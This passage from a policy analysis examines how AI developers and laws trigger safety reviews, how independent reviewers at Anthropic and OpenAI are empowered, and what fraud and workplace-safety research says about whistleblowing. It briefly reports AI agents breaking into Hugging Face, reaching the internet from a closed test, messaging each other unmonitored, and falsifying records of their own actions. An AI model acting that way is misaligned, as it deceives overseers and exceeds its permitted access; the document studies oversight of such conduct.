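Two legal researchers, Arnold and Llerena (2026), had already explained in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* why the hack might not have to be reported. Three of the four kinds of critical safety incident require actual harm at a level the hack didn't reach. The fourth kind is deception, and the agents arguably did deceive OpenAI, in a test that wasn't designed to make them attack a real company. But a report is due only if the deception also shows a materially increased catastrophic risk, which is hard to establish from an attack that injured nobody and did limited financial damage.

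They argue that this is in the wrong order, because the state needs a report to find out whether the incident was serious, but the law requires a report only if it was. Later events support them. On 26 August, more than two weeks after the hearing, METR revealed that agents had researched how to falsify the records of their own actions, and that about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated contained small falsifications. This strong evidence of deception came from a review that the law hadn't required.

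Chen (2026), in *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, reported in August that OpenAI itself wanted SB 53 extended to cover models that bypass another organisation's security controls. That would be a big improvement, since Hugging Face could tell that someone had broken in without having to decide what counts as deception or catastrophic risk.

### Four harder cases

*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) counts events that could have caused harm but didn't as incidents. The agents' internet access in May was such a near miss. It probably wouldn't have counted under the state laws, since it hurt nobody. Under the EU Code, it could have required OpenAI to reassess its framework, but only if someone had recognised what it meant. A rule that named the event, such as "a model reaches the internet from a closed environment", would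 have depended less on the insight of the person who noticed it.

**A missed deadline** is the easiest event to put in a rule because checking the date is enough to establish it. Yet none of the state laws makes a late evaluation a reportable incident. Outsiders can spot a missed deadline only if the company promised to publish something, as in the disputed complaint about OpenAI's loss-of-control ratings, which *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) also covered.

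**Many small incidents.** A company that judges incidents one at a time will miss patterns. In July METR proposed that companies log all cases of agents acting against their developers' intentions and investigate the most serious ones in depth, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. A company could also start a review when the number of incidents reaches a set level. Suppose its agents break out of their permitted limits in minor ways four times in an average month, and nine or more cases in a month start a review. If the cases are independent, chance alone will start a review about once every four years. If the underlying rate doubles to eight a month, there is a 41% chance each month of starting a review, so the company should notice within two or three months on average.

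These figures are invented, and the assumption that cases are independent is weak. The July agents copied one another, so a single cause can produce hundreds of cases in a day. The company would do better to count separate causes, which again takes judgment.

Many triggers depend on the company's own conclusion that a model is "significantly more capable" or that an incident is "critical", and the company has an interest in the answer. OpenAI's dispute with the Midas Project over GPT-5.3-Codex, described above, depended on how OpenAI read a sentence it had written. Laws can reduce this problem by starting the reporting deadline at reasonable belief that an incident has occurred, as New York does. A company can also decide in advance what to do when in doubt. Under OpenAI's 30-minute rule, the test pauses unless staff establish that the alert was false.

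### For and against automatic triggers

The main advantage of an automatic trigger is that no one has to take a personal risk to start a review. No employee had to risk their career to raise the alert on 19 July, while three OpenAI researchers who later raised safety concerns had by then lost their jobs, for reasons that remain in dispute. The company also can't dismiss an automatic alert as the complaint of a disgruntled employee, and if the alert goes to more than one person, a manager can't quietly decide that it isn't worth passing on.

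The objection about narrow definitions is right about the current state laws, but better drafting could fix much of the problem. Arnold and Llerena suggest using broader definitions for lighter duties. If a company only has to send a short notice, the law can cover unexpected behaviour and security failures that hurt nobody. It can keep the narrow definitions for more burdensome duties.

It is harder to stop a company from classifying its own events, since it usually knows about them first and understands them best. Naming the events that start a review helps, as does letting someone else decide. Anthropic, for example, allows its trust to decide that a report is significantly redacted.

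Undetected failures are the most serious problem for automatic triggers, because no trigger can be worded to catch them. The agents had been exchanging messages since May, and the monitoring that might have caught them wasn't running on those tests. A company with poor monitoring will record fewer incidents than a careful one, and may look safer as a result. Automatic triggers therefore need to be combined with a way of checking that monitoring is on that doesn't depend on detecting incidents, such as the scheduled audits in the previous section.

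Arnold and Llerena warn that if a duty applies only when a company carries out a risk assessment, and no rule sets a minimum for assessments, the company has a reason to do fewer of them or to do them badly.

### When the missing evaluation is the alarm

The engineer's colleagues have done this, perhaps without meaning to. Many risk thresholds depend on an evaluation to show that a model has crossed them. If nobody runs the evaluation, there is no score, and the threshold can't start a review.

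None of the state laws would have required an incident report by day 21, since the model isn't known to have hurt or deceived anyone. SB 53 does require large developers to send the state a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months, but a developer that hasn't done an assessment may have nothing to summarise. Google DeepMind's alert thresholds also depend on test results. OpenAI's alerts are triggered by what models do, so they wouldn't go off if staff left out a step.

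Anthropic's 30-day rule would apply only if the company determined that the model posed much greater risks, which is difficult without testing it. For its regular risk reports, though, Anthropic automatically counts any internal model it deploys for large-scale, fully autonomous research as posing such risks. This criterion depends on how staff use the model, so it applies even if somebody has skipped the evaluation.

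The EU Code comes closest to covering the case. If the engineer's company has signed it, the company must assess its framework early when it has reasonable grounds to think that its adherence is materially undermined, and skipping an evaluation is a failure to adhere. One late test of a harmless model may not be enough to require an early assessment, but several missing tests probably would be, once someone found them.

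A missing evaluation would be a better trigger. Whenever staff can use a model that has no completed evaluation, the nightly check from the previous section could alert both the head of internal audit and the person who approves access. These two could then have one working day to see the test output or suspend access, a deadline that borrows from OpenAI's 30-minute rule. If the evaluation exists but someone filed it late, the team loses a day at most. If it doesn't exist, staff stop using the model and the head of internal audit opens an investigation, probably before the engineer has spoken to her manager.

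The check would still miss a falsified record or a model left out of the company's records. The engineer could have noticed either, so her company would still need a reporting channel she was willing to use.

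## Who may open a review, and who may narrow or stop it

An alert about a missing evaluation does little good if the chief executive can tell the head of internal audit to ignore it. He could also let her investigate but restrict her to the paperwork, keep her findings from the board, or replace her after she reports.

When a company calls a reviewer independent, there are therefore five powers to check:

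1. **Opening.** Can she start a review without anyone's permission?
2. **Scope.** Does she decide what it covers?
3. **Access.** Can she get the records she asks for and talk to staff in private?
4. **Publication.** Can she publish her findings, or at least send them to someone outside management?
5. **Tenure.** Is she safe from removal by the people she reviews?

A reviewer can have some of these powers but not others. The researchers who examined the Hugging Face break-in could read tens of thousands of the agents' messages and files, but OpenAI chose which dates and subjects they could study.

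### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

The trust can require Anthropic to get an outside review of a whole risk report or any part of one. The review can be public or private, and the policy doesn't specify who decides.

Anthropic picks the reviewers, but it has to consult the board and get the trust's approval. A reviewing organisation may not have a financial interest in Anthropic. The people doing the review and their superiors may not have a financial interest either, and they may not be close to anyone who works at Anthropic. Anthropic also says reviewers shouldn't depend entirely on it and similar companies for their revenue and reputation. The trust can start a review, and it can reject a reviewer who seems too friendly to Anthropic.

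But the trust can only ask for a review of Anthropic's own account of its risks. If the engineer told a trustee about the skipped evaluation, the trustee could request a review of the relevant part of the next risk report, but the policy does not let the trust order an investigation of the breach itself.

Reviewers receive the report with very few redactions, and Anthropic "expects" to spend some time on their questions. They have no right to the underlying records or to interviews. Anthropic has sometimes given more. For METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which covers part of the February 2026 risk report, it gave METR five passages omitted from the report's public version, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. Except for confidential information, reviewers may publish anything, including complaints about how Anthropic treated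 them.

The board could also abolish the trust's right to request reviews over the trustees' objections, because it needs only to act "in consultation with" the trust when it approves changes to the policy. Doing so would be awkward, since the trust elects directors.

### OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

OpenAI's committee has more direct power over models. OpenAI said in September 2024 that the committee, together with the full board, could delay a release until the company had dealt with safety concerns. According to Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group that follows OpenAI's restructuring, the committee can also require the company to reduce risks.

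A board committee can normally ask for a review, and OpenAI's oversaw the company's review of the Hugging Face break-in. Its main weakness is that it relies on the company for information. The company's leaders brief it on safety evaluations, and the compliance team decides whether to pass on an employee's safety concern, so the committee won't know to ask about a skipped evaluation if neither reports it.

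Directors can also lose their seats. Three of the four directors who voted to remove Sam Altman in 2023 left the board within two weeks. They had the formal power to remove him, but most of the staff had threatened to quit.

### METR inside Anthropic

METR has the broadest terms of any outside assessor at the two companies. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) announced that a METR team was getting "employee-like access". Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six people have company hardware, office space and access to roughly the same systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture.

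Anthropic has no veto over what METR publishes about Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices. It can require redactions in narrowly defined categories, and METR may publicly question those redactions without revealing the redacted material. Days earlier, Reuters had reported that both Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what reviewers could publish.

A separate METR study shows that redactions can limit a review without preventing a critical conclusion. In November, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to Boston 25 News' *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. Redactions kept METR from giving more detailed estimates, and Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic founder, accepted that they made METR's work harder to check. METR still published its conclusion that Anthropic's public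 risk report understated the acceleration.

METR doesn't take payment for its work, so it wouldn't lose a fee if Anthropic ended the arrangement, but a paid evaluator would. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic will pay the consultancy Accenture to embed evaluators, though Anthropic says pooled or government funding would be better. Evaluators in the lowest of Anthropic's three access tiers also need the company's approval to publish.

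### OpenAI's four assessors

In September 2026 Altman promised outside evaluators "employee-like access". Two months later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations, each with a defined task:

- **Apollo Research** is examining whether models try to subvert human control and whether OpenAI would notice. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working there for four months.
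- **METR** is looking for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. It sets its own priorities within that run.
- **Transluce**, a nonprofit research lab, is checking the quality of OpenAI's alignment evaluations over six weeks.
- **Goodfire**, which studies the inner workings of models, is helping to monitor and debug training runs. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* notes that its "primary audience" is OpenAI's own researchers.

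OpenAI has much more control over these projects than Anthropic has over METR's. METR had proposed a broader survey of misalignment, and OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote to its announcement that the agreed scope is "less expansive". EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) quotes Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, saying that OpenAI treated the job as covering "one part of one model's training". OpenAI told NPR that no standards exist yet for this kind of work and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

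Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* is unusually open about the pilot's terms. OpenAI approves the staff Transluce sends and decides whether to grant further access. Transluce can't publish results about models that only OpenAI's staff use. But it will say publicly which requests OpenAI refused, and it can take disputes about access or redactions to the Safety and Security Committee. Transluce also gives the committee its complete findings, so the directors get information that management hasn't edited.

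| Review body | Opening | Scope | Access | Publication | Tenure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long-Term Benefit Trust | Yes, for risk reports | Can pick a section | Briefings; its reviewers see a nearly complete report | Reviewers can publish | The board could end its review power |
| Safety and Security Committee | Probably, as a board committee | Probably | Management's briefings; assessors' findings | Unclear | Directors can lose their seats |
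| METR at Anthropic | Probably, within its access | Broad | Most internal systems | Yes, with narrow redactions | No announced protection |
| OpenAI's assessors | Only within an agreed task | Agreed with OpenAI | What OpenAI approves | Yes, with redactions | No announced protection |

### Can a tip from staff start an inquiry?

No outside assessor at either company has announced that it may open an inquiry because of something an employee told it, or that it must look into what it hears.

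Neither Reuters nor UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* mentions tips when describing the terms of METR's access to Anthropic. UA.News reports that Anthropic encourages staff to share information with METR as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks. METR can also look at internal systems and publish on the company's practices. If the engineer worked there, she could probably tell METR informally about the skipped evaluation, and METR could probably check. But METR might decide that other work was more important, and neither account mentions an obligation to tell her so.

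The engineer would have a harder time at OpenAI. Apollo may speak only to employees OpenAI has authorised, though it can suggest names, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. If anyone else approaches Apollo, it has to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI could therefore learn that the engineer had approached Apollo before Apollo learned what she wanted to say.

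Companies have a reason to control these conversations, because a researcher might accidentally reveal valuable secrets. But OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers only weeks before, and two of them say it objected to their contact with outside organisations. An employee who isn't on the list will probably keep quiet. OpenAI's policy on raising concerns wouldn't reassure her much either, since it protects reports to public authorities and Apollo isn't one.

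Even if Apollo heard her out, it could publish what staff told it only if OpenAI formally confirmed the information or Apollo could establish it independently. If OpenAI refused to confirm it, Apollo could say so and explain how that limited its conclusions. thezvi's post *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* describes these terms and raises the more basic objection that none of the four projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. The skipped evaluation would therefore fall outside all of them.

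Transluce's announcement doesn't mention tips. Transluce has the right to go directly to the Safety and Security Committee with disagreements about its working conditions, though a director it was already talking to would presumably listen to other concerns.

Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) describes a broader role, in which embedded evaluators speak directly to employees, report incidents and verify that a company keeps its safety commitments. That role would cover the engineer's case, but Anthropic says many details are still unsettled.

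### The 2019 dispute over an urgent complaint

Inspectors general are a good test of how much legal protection adds, because Congress has written most of the five powers into law. An agency head generally can't stop an inspector general from starting, carrying out or finishing an investigation. One exception is that the Secretary of Defense can halt an investigation to protect national security, but Congress must then be told and given the Secretary's reasons.

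These protections failed in 2019 over the definition of "urgent concern". On 12 August an intelligence officer filed a complaint alleging that President Trump was using his office to solicit foreign interference in the 2020 election. Much of it was about a July phone call in which Trump asked Ukraine's president to look into Joe Biden. Michael Atkinson, the intelligence community's inspector general, found the complaint credible and judged it an urgent concern. On 26 August he sent it to Joseph Maguire, the acting Director of National Intelligence, who by law had seven days to forward it to the intelligence committees of Congress.

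Maguire asked the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel whether he had to send the complaint to Congress. The office concluded that he did not, because an urgent concern must be about an intelligence activity under the Director's authority, and a president's conversation with a foreign leader was not one. The department's criminal division looked at the matter instead and took no action.

This reading of the statute was plausible, and so was Atkinson's reply that protecting elections from foreign interference was part of the Director's job. The problem was that the Justice Department settled the disagreement by deciding that nobody had to forward the complaint. The complaint was about the head of the executive branch and also named the attorney general, who ran the department. Nearly 70 inspectors general later signed a letter warning that the department's opinion would discourage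 whistleblowers.

Atkinson had the power to find the complaint credible but not to send it to Congress. On 9 September he wrote to the House intelligence committee to say that a complaint existed. His letter led to two weeks of political pressure, and the administration handed the complaint over on 25 September. That was 44 days after the officer filed it, whereas the statutory procedure would have taken 21 days.

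Trump dismissed Atkinson in April 2020, saying he no longer had full confidence in him. The law that left inspectors general to decide whether a matter is urgent was not passed until 2022.

### The dismissals of January 2025

The 2022 law also tried to make dismissals harder by requiring the president to give Congress 30 days' notice and "detailed and case-specific reasons" before removing an inspector general.

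On 24 January 2025, four days into his second term, Trump dismissed at least 17 inspectors general with immediate effect, in short emails that cited "changing priorities". Eight of them sued. In September 2025 Ana Reyes, a federal district judge in Washington, ruled that the dismissals had broken the law, but she refused to reinstate the eight. She reasoned that the president could give the required notice and dismiss them again 30 days later.

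Under that ruling, the law guarantees an inspector general a month's warning and an explanation, and a court may not restore her job if she gets neither. This is much weaker than protection from removal, but Congress could use the month to object, and the inspector general could use it to finish a report or tell a committee what she was working on.

However, dismissing the head of an office doesn't necessarily end its work. Robert Storch, the Defense Department's inspector general, was among those dismissed, but his acting successor reviewed the Signal messages and found against the Defense Secretary. The office still had its staff, its legal right to records and a Congress that expected a report. An embedded assessor has no comparable institution to support her if a developer dismisses her. A contract could provide some of this support, for example by requiring the company to give the board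 committee notice and written reasons before ending her access, and by letting her report what she had found so far.

### Should the person in charge decide?

The case against letting the head of a safety programme decide whether to review it applies even if he is honest. Suppose he approved a testing process and told the board that it works, and an employee now says it failed. If he opens a review and she is right, he has to explain himself to the board, whereas if he declines, probably nobody will ask him about it. He will also judge her claim using the same beliefs that led him to approve the process, so if he was wrong about the process, he is likely to be wrong about her claim.

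Anthropic's RSO is in this position when a report concerns a deployment he approved. The company's promise to investigate every report limits his discretion, but he also makes "judgment calls on policy interpretation and application". He could decide that the policy never required the missing evaluation, which would leave no noncompliance to investigate. The Office of Legal Counsel did much the same in 2019 when it interpreted the definition without examining the facts.

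A common objection to letting outsiders open a review is that only insiders understand the technology well enough to know what deserves one. OpenAI makes a version of this argument in its policy, which describes resolving safety concerns as a "high context endeavor". The argument has some merit. The staff who handled OpenAI's outage in July misread it because they didn't know about the agents' messages, and an outsider would probably have done no better.

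But those people were insiders too, and the context they lacked existed elsewhere in the company. That is a better reason for a reviewer to ask several teams what they know than for one executive to decide alone. Deciding to open a review also takes less expertise than conducting one. The head of internal audit can ask researchers whether a missing test matters, then decide for herself whether to open a review.

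Technical staff should advise on what a review covers, because someone who has never trained a model may ask for the wrong logs, or demand a month of work to settle something a researcher could explain in ten minutes. If the reviewer narrows the scope on their advice, she can record who gave it and why she took it.

### Second recipients, written reasons and appeals

Anthropic lets its staff choose who receives a report, but this only helps employees who know whom to avoid. Automatically sending every report to two people would also protect those who don't.

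When a complaint goes to two recipients, a serious concern is less likely to be dropped if they judge it independently. Suppose each would wrongly drop 30% of serious concerns. If they judge separately, both will drop only 9%. If the second follows the first half the time and judges separately otherwise, both will drop nearly 20%. Two recipients who report to the same chief executive may be closer to the second case, and neither will be much use if the complaint is about the chief executive, so at least one should report to the board.

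The easiest remedy is to require written reasons. Whoever closes a case would state what she checked, what she found and which rule she applied, and the board committee would get a copy. Some reasons may be as uninformative as "no breach identified", but a director can check a claim such as "the policy doesn't require this evaluation for internal models" against the policy.

The employee should also be able to appeal to the board committee if someone closes her case, though OpenAI's policy doesn't provide for such an appeal. She could file it through an anonymous reporting tool. Too many appeals would overwhelm part-time directors, so the committee might accept only those about a specific commitment or a material risk. It could get technical advice from an embedded assessor, if the assessor's contract allows it, instead of from the executive whose decision it is reviewing.

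## Which channels find problems

Appeals, written reasons and second recipients help only after somebody has complained. How far a company can depend on them comes down to how many of its problems complaints bring to light. The argument for relying on complaints has three premises:

1. People inside an organisation learn about its problems before anyone else.
2. Those people report what they know, and somebody responds.
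3. The problems they report are the most serious ones.

If all three are true, a company can mostly wait for complaints, press reports and incidents, and save the cost of scheduled audits. There is very little published evidence from AI developers on any of the three. Researchers have tested them on fraud and workplace safety, with mixed results.

### Do insiders know first?

The best-known figures on fraud come from *Occupational Fraud 2026*, the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners' report on 2,402 cases from 143 countries and territories. In each case, a professional examiner investigated a fraud that someone had committed against the organisation they worked for. According to Folsom Local News' *84% of fraudsters show at least one behavioral red flag* (2026), tips exposed 43% of these frauds. The accounting firm Porte Brown's summary, *New Report Sheds Light on Recent Fraud Trends*,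 attributes 55% of the tips to employees, 21% to customers and 11% to vendors. Employees' tips therefore exposed just under a quarter of all the frauds.

In ACFE's *Occupational Fraud 2024* (2024), tips exposed more than three times as many frauds as the next most common method. In the 2018 edition, internal audit accounted for 15% of detections and management review for 13%. In an older edition, described by The American Genius, external audits caught only 3% of frauds, fewer than the 7% discovered by accident.

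Tips also tend to expose fraud sooner. *The Difficulty of Being Good* (Soltes, 2018) cites 2016 figures in which the typical fraud had lasted 17 months when a tip exposed it, 24 months when external auditors did and 36 months when law enforcement did. But 17 months is still a very slow pace for finding problems at an AI developer.

These figures probably exaggerate the importance of tips somewhat, because the sample contains only frauds that reached a professional examiner. A tip is a common reason to hire an examiner, whereas a manager who finds a small theft may just dismiss the thief.

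Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2009), in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, used a different sample and got a lower figure for employees. They studied 216 alleged frauds between 1996 and 2004 at American companies with more than $750 million in assets. They started from investors' lawsuits, left out those that looked frivolous, and read about 800 news articles per case to work out who had first forced the matter into the open. In about a third of the cases it was the company itself, usually after a change of management or a financial crisis. In the other 152, the main shares were:

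| Who exposed the fraud | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Employees | 17% |
| Short sellers, who profit when a share price falls | 14.5% |
| Financial analysts who follow the company's shares | About 14% |
| The press | 13% |
| Industry regulators | 13% |
| Auditors | 10.5% |
| The SEC | 7% |

The press did much better in large cases. When Dyck and colleagues weighted each fraud by the fines and settlements that followed, the press's share rose to 24%, while the auditors' share fell to 7%. This may be because exposing a huge fraud can help a journalist get a better job, while few readers care about a small one. Employees may deserve some of the credit, because one of them could have secretly tipped off the reporter. The shares also depend on how the researchers assigned credit. For Enron, they credited the Texas edition of the Wall Street Journal and not Sherron Watkins, the employee whom most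 accounts call the whistleblower, because events were already under way when she disclosed what she knew.

The premise that insiders know first is mostly right. Access to inside information raised the chance that someone would expose a fraud by 15 percentage points. But this advantage faded in the largest cases, and employees exposed only about one in six of the frauds that the company hadn't revealed itself.

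The low figures for auditors are also less discouraging than they seem, because what auditors find depends heavily on what they are told to look for. Auditors' share of detections rose from 6% to 24% after the Enron and WorldCom scandals, when a new standard gave accountants more responsibility for finding fraud.

### Do people report what they know?

Most workers don't complain when their employer breaks labour rules, at least in American shops and restaurants. In *Labor Standards Compliance and Worker Complaints*, Weil, Costa and Schneider (2026) surveyed retail and food service workers about violations, such as unpaid overtime, and how they responded. About 38% had experienced a violation. Of those, 26.5% complained, mainly to management, and just 1.4% reported it to a state or federal agency. The researchers attribute the gap to fear of retaliation. Complaints to the government were about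 eight times as common among union members.

Suppose a dozen people know about the engineer's skipped evaluation and each has a 26.5% chance of complaining to someone. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one complains is over 97%. If each has a 1.4% chance of going to a public authority, the chance that at least one does is about 16%.

Both results are too optimistic, because colleagues have the same manager and the same worries, and each may assume that another has already spoken. The workers in the survey were also complaining about their own pay, while the engineer has nothing to gain personally. Still, the results differ greatly depending on whether telling a manager counts as a complaint, because most complaints go to managers.

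More than 22% of American workers say fear of retaliation would keep them from reporting unsafe conditions, according to The Regulatory Review's *Reforming Occupational Enforcement* (2024). The article describes legal scholar Daiquiri Steele's proposal that agencies rely on regular checks instead of waiting for employees to come forward.

The fear has some basis. In the fraud cases Dyck and colleagues studied, 45% of the employees who blew the whistle hid their identity. Of those who gave their names, 82% said they had lost their jobs, resigned under pressure or had their duties significantly changed. These are allegations by employees who decided that speaking up was worth the risk. Others may have stayed silent because they expected worse.

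Financial rewards seem to encourage employees to report fraud. When a company defrauds the US government, an employee who brings the case can receive between 15% and 30% of what the government recovers. Such cases are common in healthcare, where employees exposed 41% of the frauds, compared with 14% in other industries. But the researchers found no evidence that the whistleblower protections in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act had made any difference. Healthcare may be unusual in other ways, and employees whose cases succeeded received an average of $46.7 million, which no AI developer is likely to offer for reporting a missing test. Even so, the Sarbanes-Oxley finding is a reason not to expect much from a promise of non-retaliation.

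Outside auditors have a reason to keep quiet too. Half of those who exposed a fraud lost the client within about a year, compared with around 15% of auditors who worked for a fraudulent company and didn't expose it. The first group contains only about 16 cases, so the exact figure means little, but the finding does support the worry that an embedded assessor who depends on a developer for future work will hesitate to report that developer.

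The evidence on AI companies is thin and comes from interviews and an anonymous survey by AIWI. A large share of the current and former insiders it interviewed didn't know about their company's internal reporting system or didn't understand it. One survey respondent found it uncomfortable even to ask about the procedures. Another expected "subtle, indirect consequences" from using the official channels, rather than dismissal. A former insider said that managers were automatically told who had taken the training on internal whistleblowing, which would deter anyone who wanted to learn how to report a manager.

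In its call for companies to publish their policies, AIWI doesn't say how many people it interviewed or surveyed. It campaigns for whistleblowers, so unhappy employees may have been more willing to talk to it. The results show that some staff don't know how to report a skipped evaluation, but not what proportion of staff at OpenAI or Google DeepMind would report one. A company could easily measure how many of its staff don't know how.

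### Does anyone respond?

Eugene Soltes, a professor at Harvard Business School, tested this by contacting the hotlines of large American companies himself. He took a random sample of 250 from the 685 suitable companies in two stock market indices and sent them four invented concerns over two months:

- A city council member wants to use the company's car park for his child's school, and he may later vote on matters that affect the company.
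- A supervisor is holding back invoices.
- A colleague has appeared in a photograph of a neo-Nazi rally.
- A manager gives an account to staff who drink with the client, which disadvantages an employee who doesn't drink for religious reasons.

Each message asked the company what to do, so that a reply would show whether anyone had read it.

Soltes found at least one obstacle to reporting at 20% of the companies. Some phone lines were disconnected, and some web links led to the wrong page. One supposedly anonymous hotline accepted only messages from company email accounts. In their codes of conduct, 13% of companies, possibly including some of the same ones, explicitly discouraged anonymous reports. Companies with several recent regulatory violations were more likely to discourage them.

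Once a message got through, however, more than 90% of companies responded in reasonable time. Depending on the subject, they closed about 7% to 12% of inquiries without a reply or left them unanswered for two weeks. Many people suspect that hotlines exist only to protect companies in court, and they would expect a much worse response.

The answers were less reassuring. On the car park question, 46 companies gave a definite answer without asking for more facts, split almost evenly between yes and no. Two companies treated the withheld invoices as a human resources matter, although the concern was about false accounts. An employee who reports a safety problem could similarly get a quick, polite reply from someone who doesn't understand what she has reported.

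Soltes stopped after the first exchange to avoid wasting the companies' time, so he couldn't see whether they would have investigated properly. A company can reply to reports without investigating them. He quotes an auditor at ADT, a home security company whose hotline received more than 100 allegations of fraud a year. Before 2014, nobody investigated them adequately. One scheme prompted more than seven calls over two years and cost the company over $100,000. A proper response to the first call might have limited the loss to $7,000.

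Stubben and Welch (2020), in *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems*, analysed nearly two million internal reports to more than 1,000 listed American companies, using data from NAVEX, the company whose reporting tool Anthropic uses. Companies that received more internal reports later faced fewer lawsuits and government fines, and the amounts were smaller.

CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Internal Whistleblowing’s Counterintuitive Impact on Lawsuits and Settlements* (2018) gives figures for the effect from an earlier draft. Companies whose use of the system was one standard deviation higher had 6.9% fewer pending lawsuits over the next three years and paid 20.4% less in settlements. One standard deviation is roughly the gap between an average company and one that uses the system more than five-sixths of the others do.

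The researchers think reports let managers fix problems before they become expensive. This is plausible, but good managers may both encourage reports and avoid lawsuits for other reasons. In the draft, companies with weaker governance used their systems less, which fits either explanation. The result is better evidence against the common mistake of treating a small number of reports as a sign that all is well.

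### Do complaints point to the worst risks?

The evidence on this premise conflicts. In *Exploring the Complaints and Compliance Gap under U.S. Workplace Policies*, Weil and Pyles compared complaints with compliance under two federal laws, one on wages and hours and one on workplace safety. Complaint rates varied widely between industries, but compliance explained only a small part of the variation. An agency that relies on complaints may therefore neglect workplaces where conditions are worse but workers are less willing to complain.

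Grittner and Johnson (2020), in *Complaint-Driven Enforcement of Labor Regulations*, report the more encouraging finding that, on average, workers at more hazardous workplaces complain more often to OSHA, the workplace safety regulator. Both findings can be true, because hazards and complaints can be linked even if most of the variation remains unexplained. They also warn that if some workers find it harder to complain than others, relying on complaints could worsen existing inequalities.

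Officials who handle the complaints have a fairly good opinion of them. In interviews that ISHN, a safety trade magazine, reported some years ago, about half of OSHA's local directors and inspectors said they had received complaints from people who wanted revenge on an employer. But more than half said that almost all the complaints they saw deserved an inspection or investigation.

Another way to test the premise is to inspect workplaces at random. If complaints had already led inspectors to every serious hazard, the extra visits would achieve little. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 randomly inspected workplaces in California with 409 similar ones that inspectors could have visited but didn't. Relative to the comparison group, injury rates at the inspected workplaces fell by 9.4%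 (95% confidence interval 2.1% to 17.7%) and the cost of injuries fell by 26% (8.3% to 51.3%). The researchers found no sign that the inspections reduced employment or sales.

Officials chose the inspected firms by lottery, but the researchers didn't have the list they drew from and had to find matching firms themselves, so the comparison isn't quite a randomised experiment. For this reason the US Department of Labor's review of the work, *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss*, rates the causal evidence as moderate. The firms were all in high-injury industries, so inspecting a typical office would presumably do less. The researchers showed that random inspections find preventable harm that complaints and incidents have left in place. They didn't compare random inspections with inspections that followed complaints, so they didn't show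 that random ones are a better use of an inspector's time.

The same three researchers later studied how an agency should choose where to inspect. Johnson, Levine and Toffel (2023), in *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting*, examined an OSHA programme that assigned some of its inspections at random. Each inspection prevented an average of 2.4 serious injuries over five years, a 9% reduction. They estimated that OSHA could have prevented up to twice as many injuries by using machine learning to choose the workplaces where an inspection would prevent the most. Choosing the workplaces with the most predicted injuries would have prevented nearly as many.

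OSHA had been choosing which workplaces to inspect by their past injury rates. In *Making Workplaces Safer Through Machine Learning*, Johnson, Levine and Toffel (2024) explain that a bad record doesn't prove that a workplace is dangerous now, and that some dangerous employers won't change much after an inspection. The choice matters because OSHA and its state partners inspect fewer than 1% of workplaces a year. The researchers acknowledge that an employer may reasonably object to an inspection if nobody can explain why it was chosen.

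A complaint can be one input to such a prediction. A company's auditors could combine it with other signs that staff may have skipped a step, such as a rushed release or a new team, to decide where to look. That way they would use what the complainant knows without assuming that areas with no complaints are safe.

### The cases nobody found

All the fraud figures are limited because they cover only detected frauds. Suppose a company has 100 breaches in a year, of which staff report five, auditors find three and journalists find two. Complaints then account for half of the detected breaches but only 5% of all breaches. A researcher who saw only the ten detected cases would rate the reporting channel highly without knowing about the other 90.

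Dyck and colleagues acknowledge that their sample omits frauds that nobody caught and frauds that companies stopped before they became public. The second omission understates how much internal auditors and directors catch, because their best work is stopping frauds early. A fall in the number of detected cases is also hard to interpret, since it could mean fewer frauds or better concealment.

The survey by Weil and colleagues avoids much of this problem. They asked workers about violations whether or not anyone had complained, so they could calculate the share of known violations that led to a complaint. They still missed violations that the workers didn't notice. Random inspections can find some of those if the inspector knows what to look for and the evidence still exists.

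### What carries over to AI safety

Fraud usually leaves missing money, a false entry in the accounts and, eventually, a customer or an investor with a loss. WorldCom's auditors could find the misclassified costs because somebody had recorded them. If staff neglect a safety check, there may be no false entry and no loss, and the model may turn out to be harmless.

This makes insiders more important at an AI developer, because fewer outsiders could report a problem if insiders stayed silent. Customers and vendors supplied nearly a third of the tips about fraud, but they would rarely know whether a developer had evaluated a model that only its staff use. Short sellers and analysts couldn't tell from the company's accounts either. Journalists could find out, but probably only from an insider.

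That doesn't mean complaints will catch more. A cashier knows when her pay is short, but an engineer may not know that the framework required an evaluation, especially if another team was responsible for it. AI researchers may be more willing to speak up than cashiers because they can find other jobs easily and many care a great deal about safety. But owning shares in the company or having signed strict confidentiality agreements may make them less willing. The survey of retail workers can't show which effect is larger.

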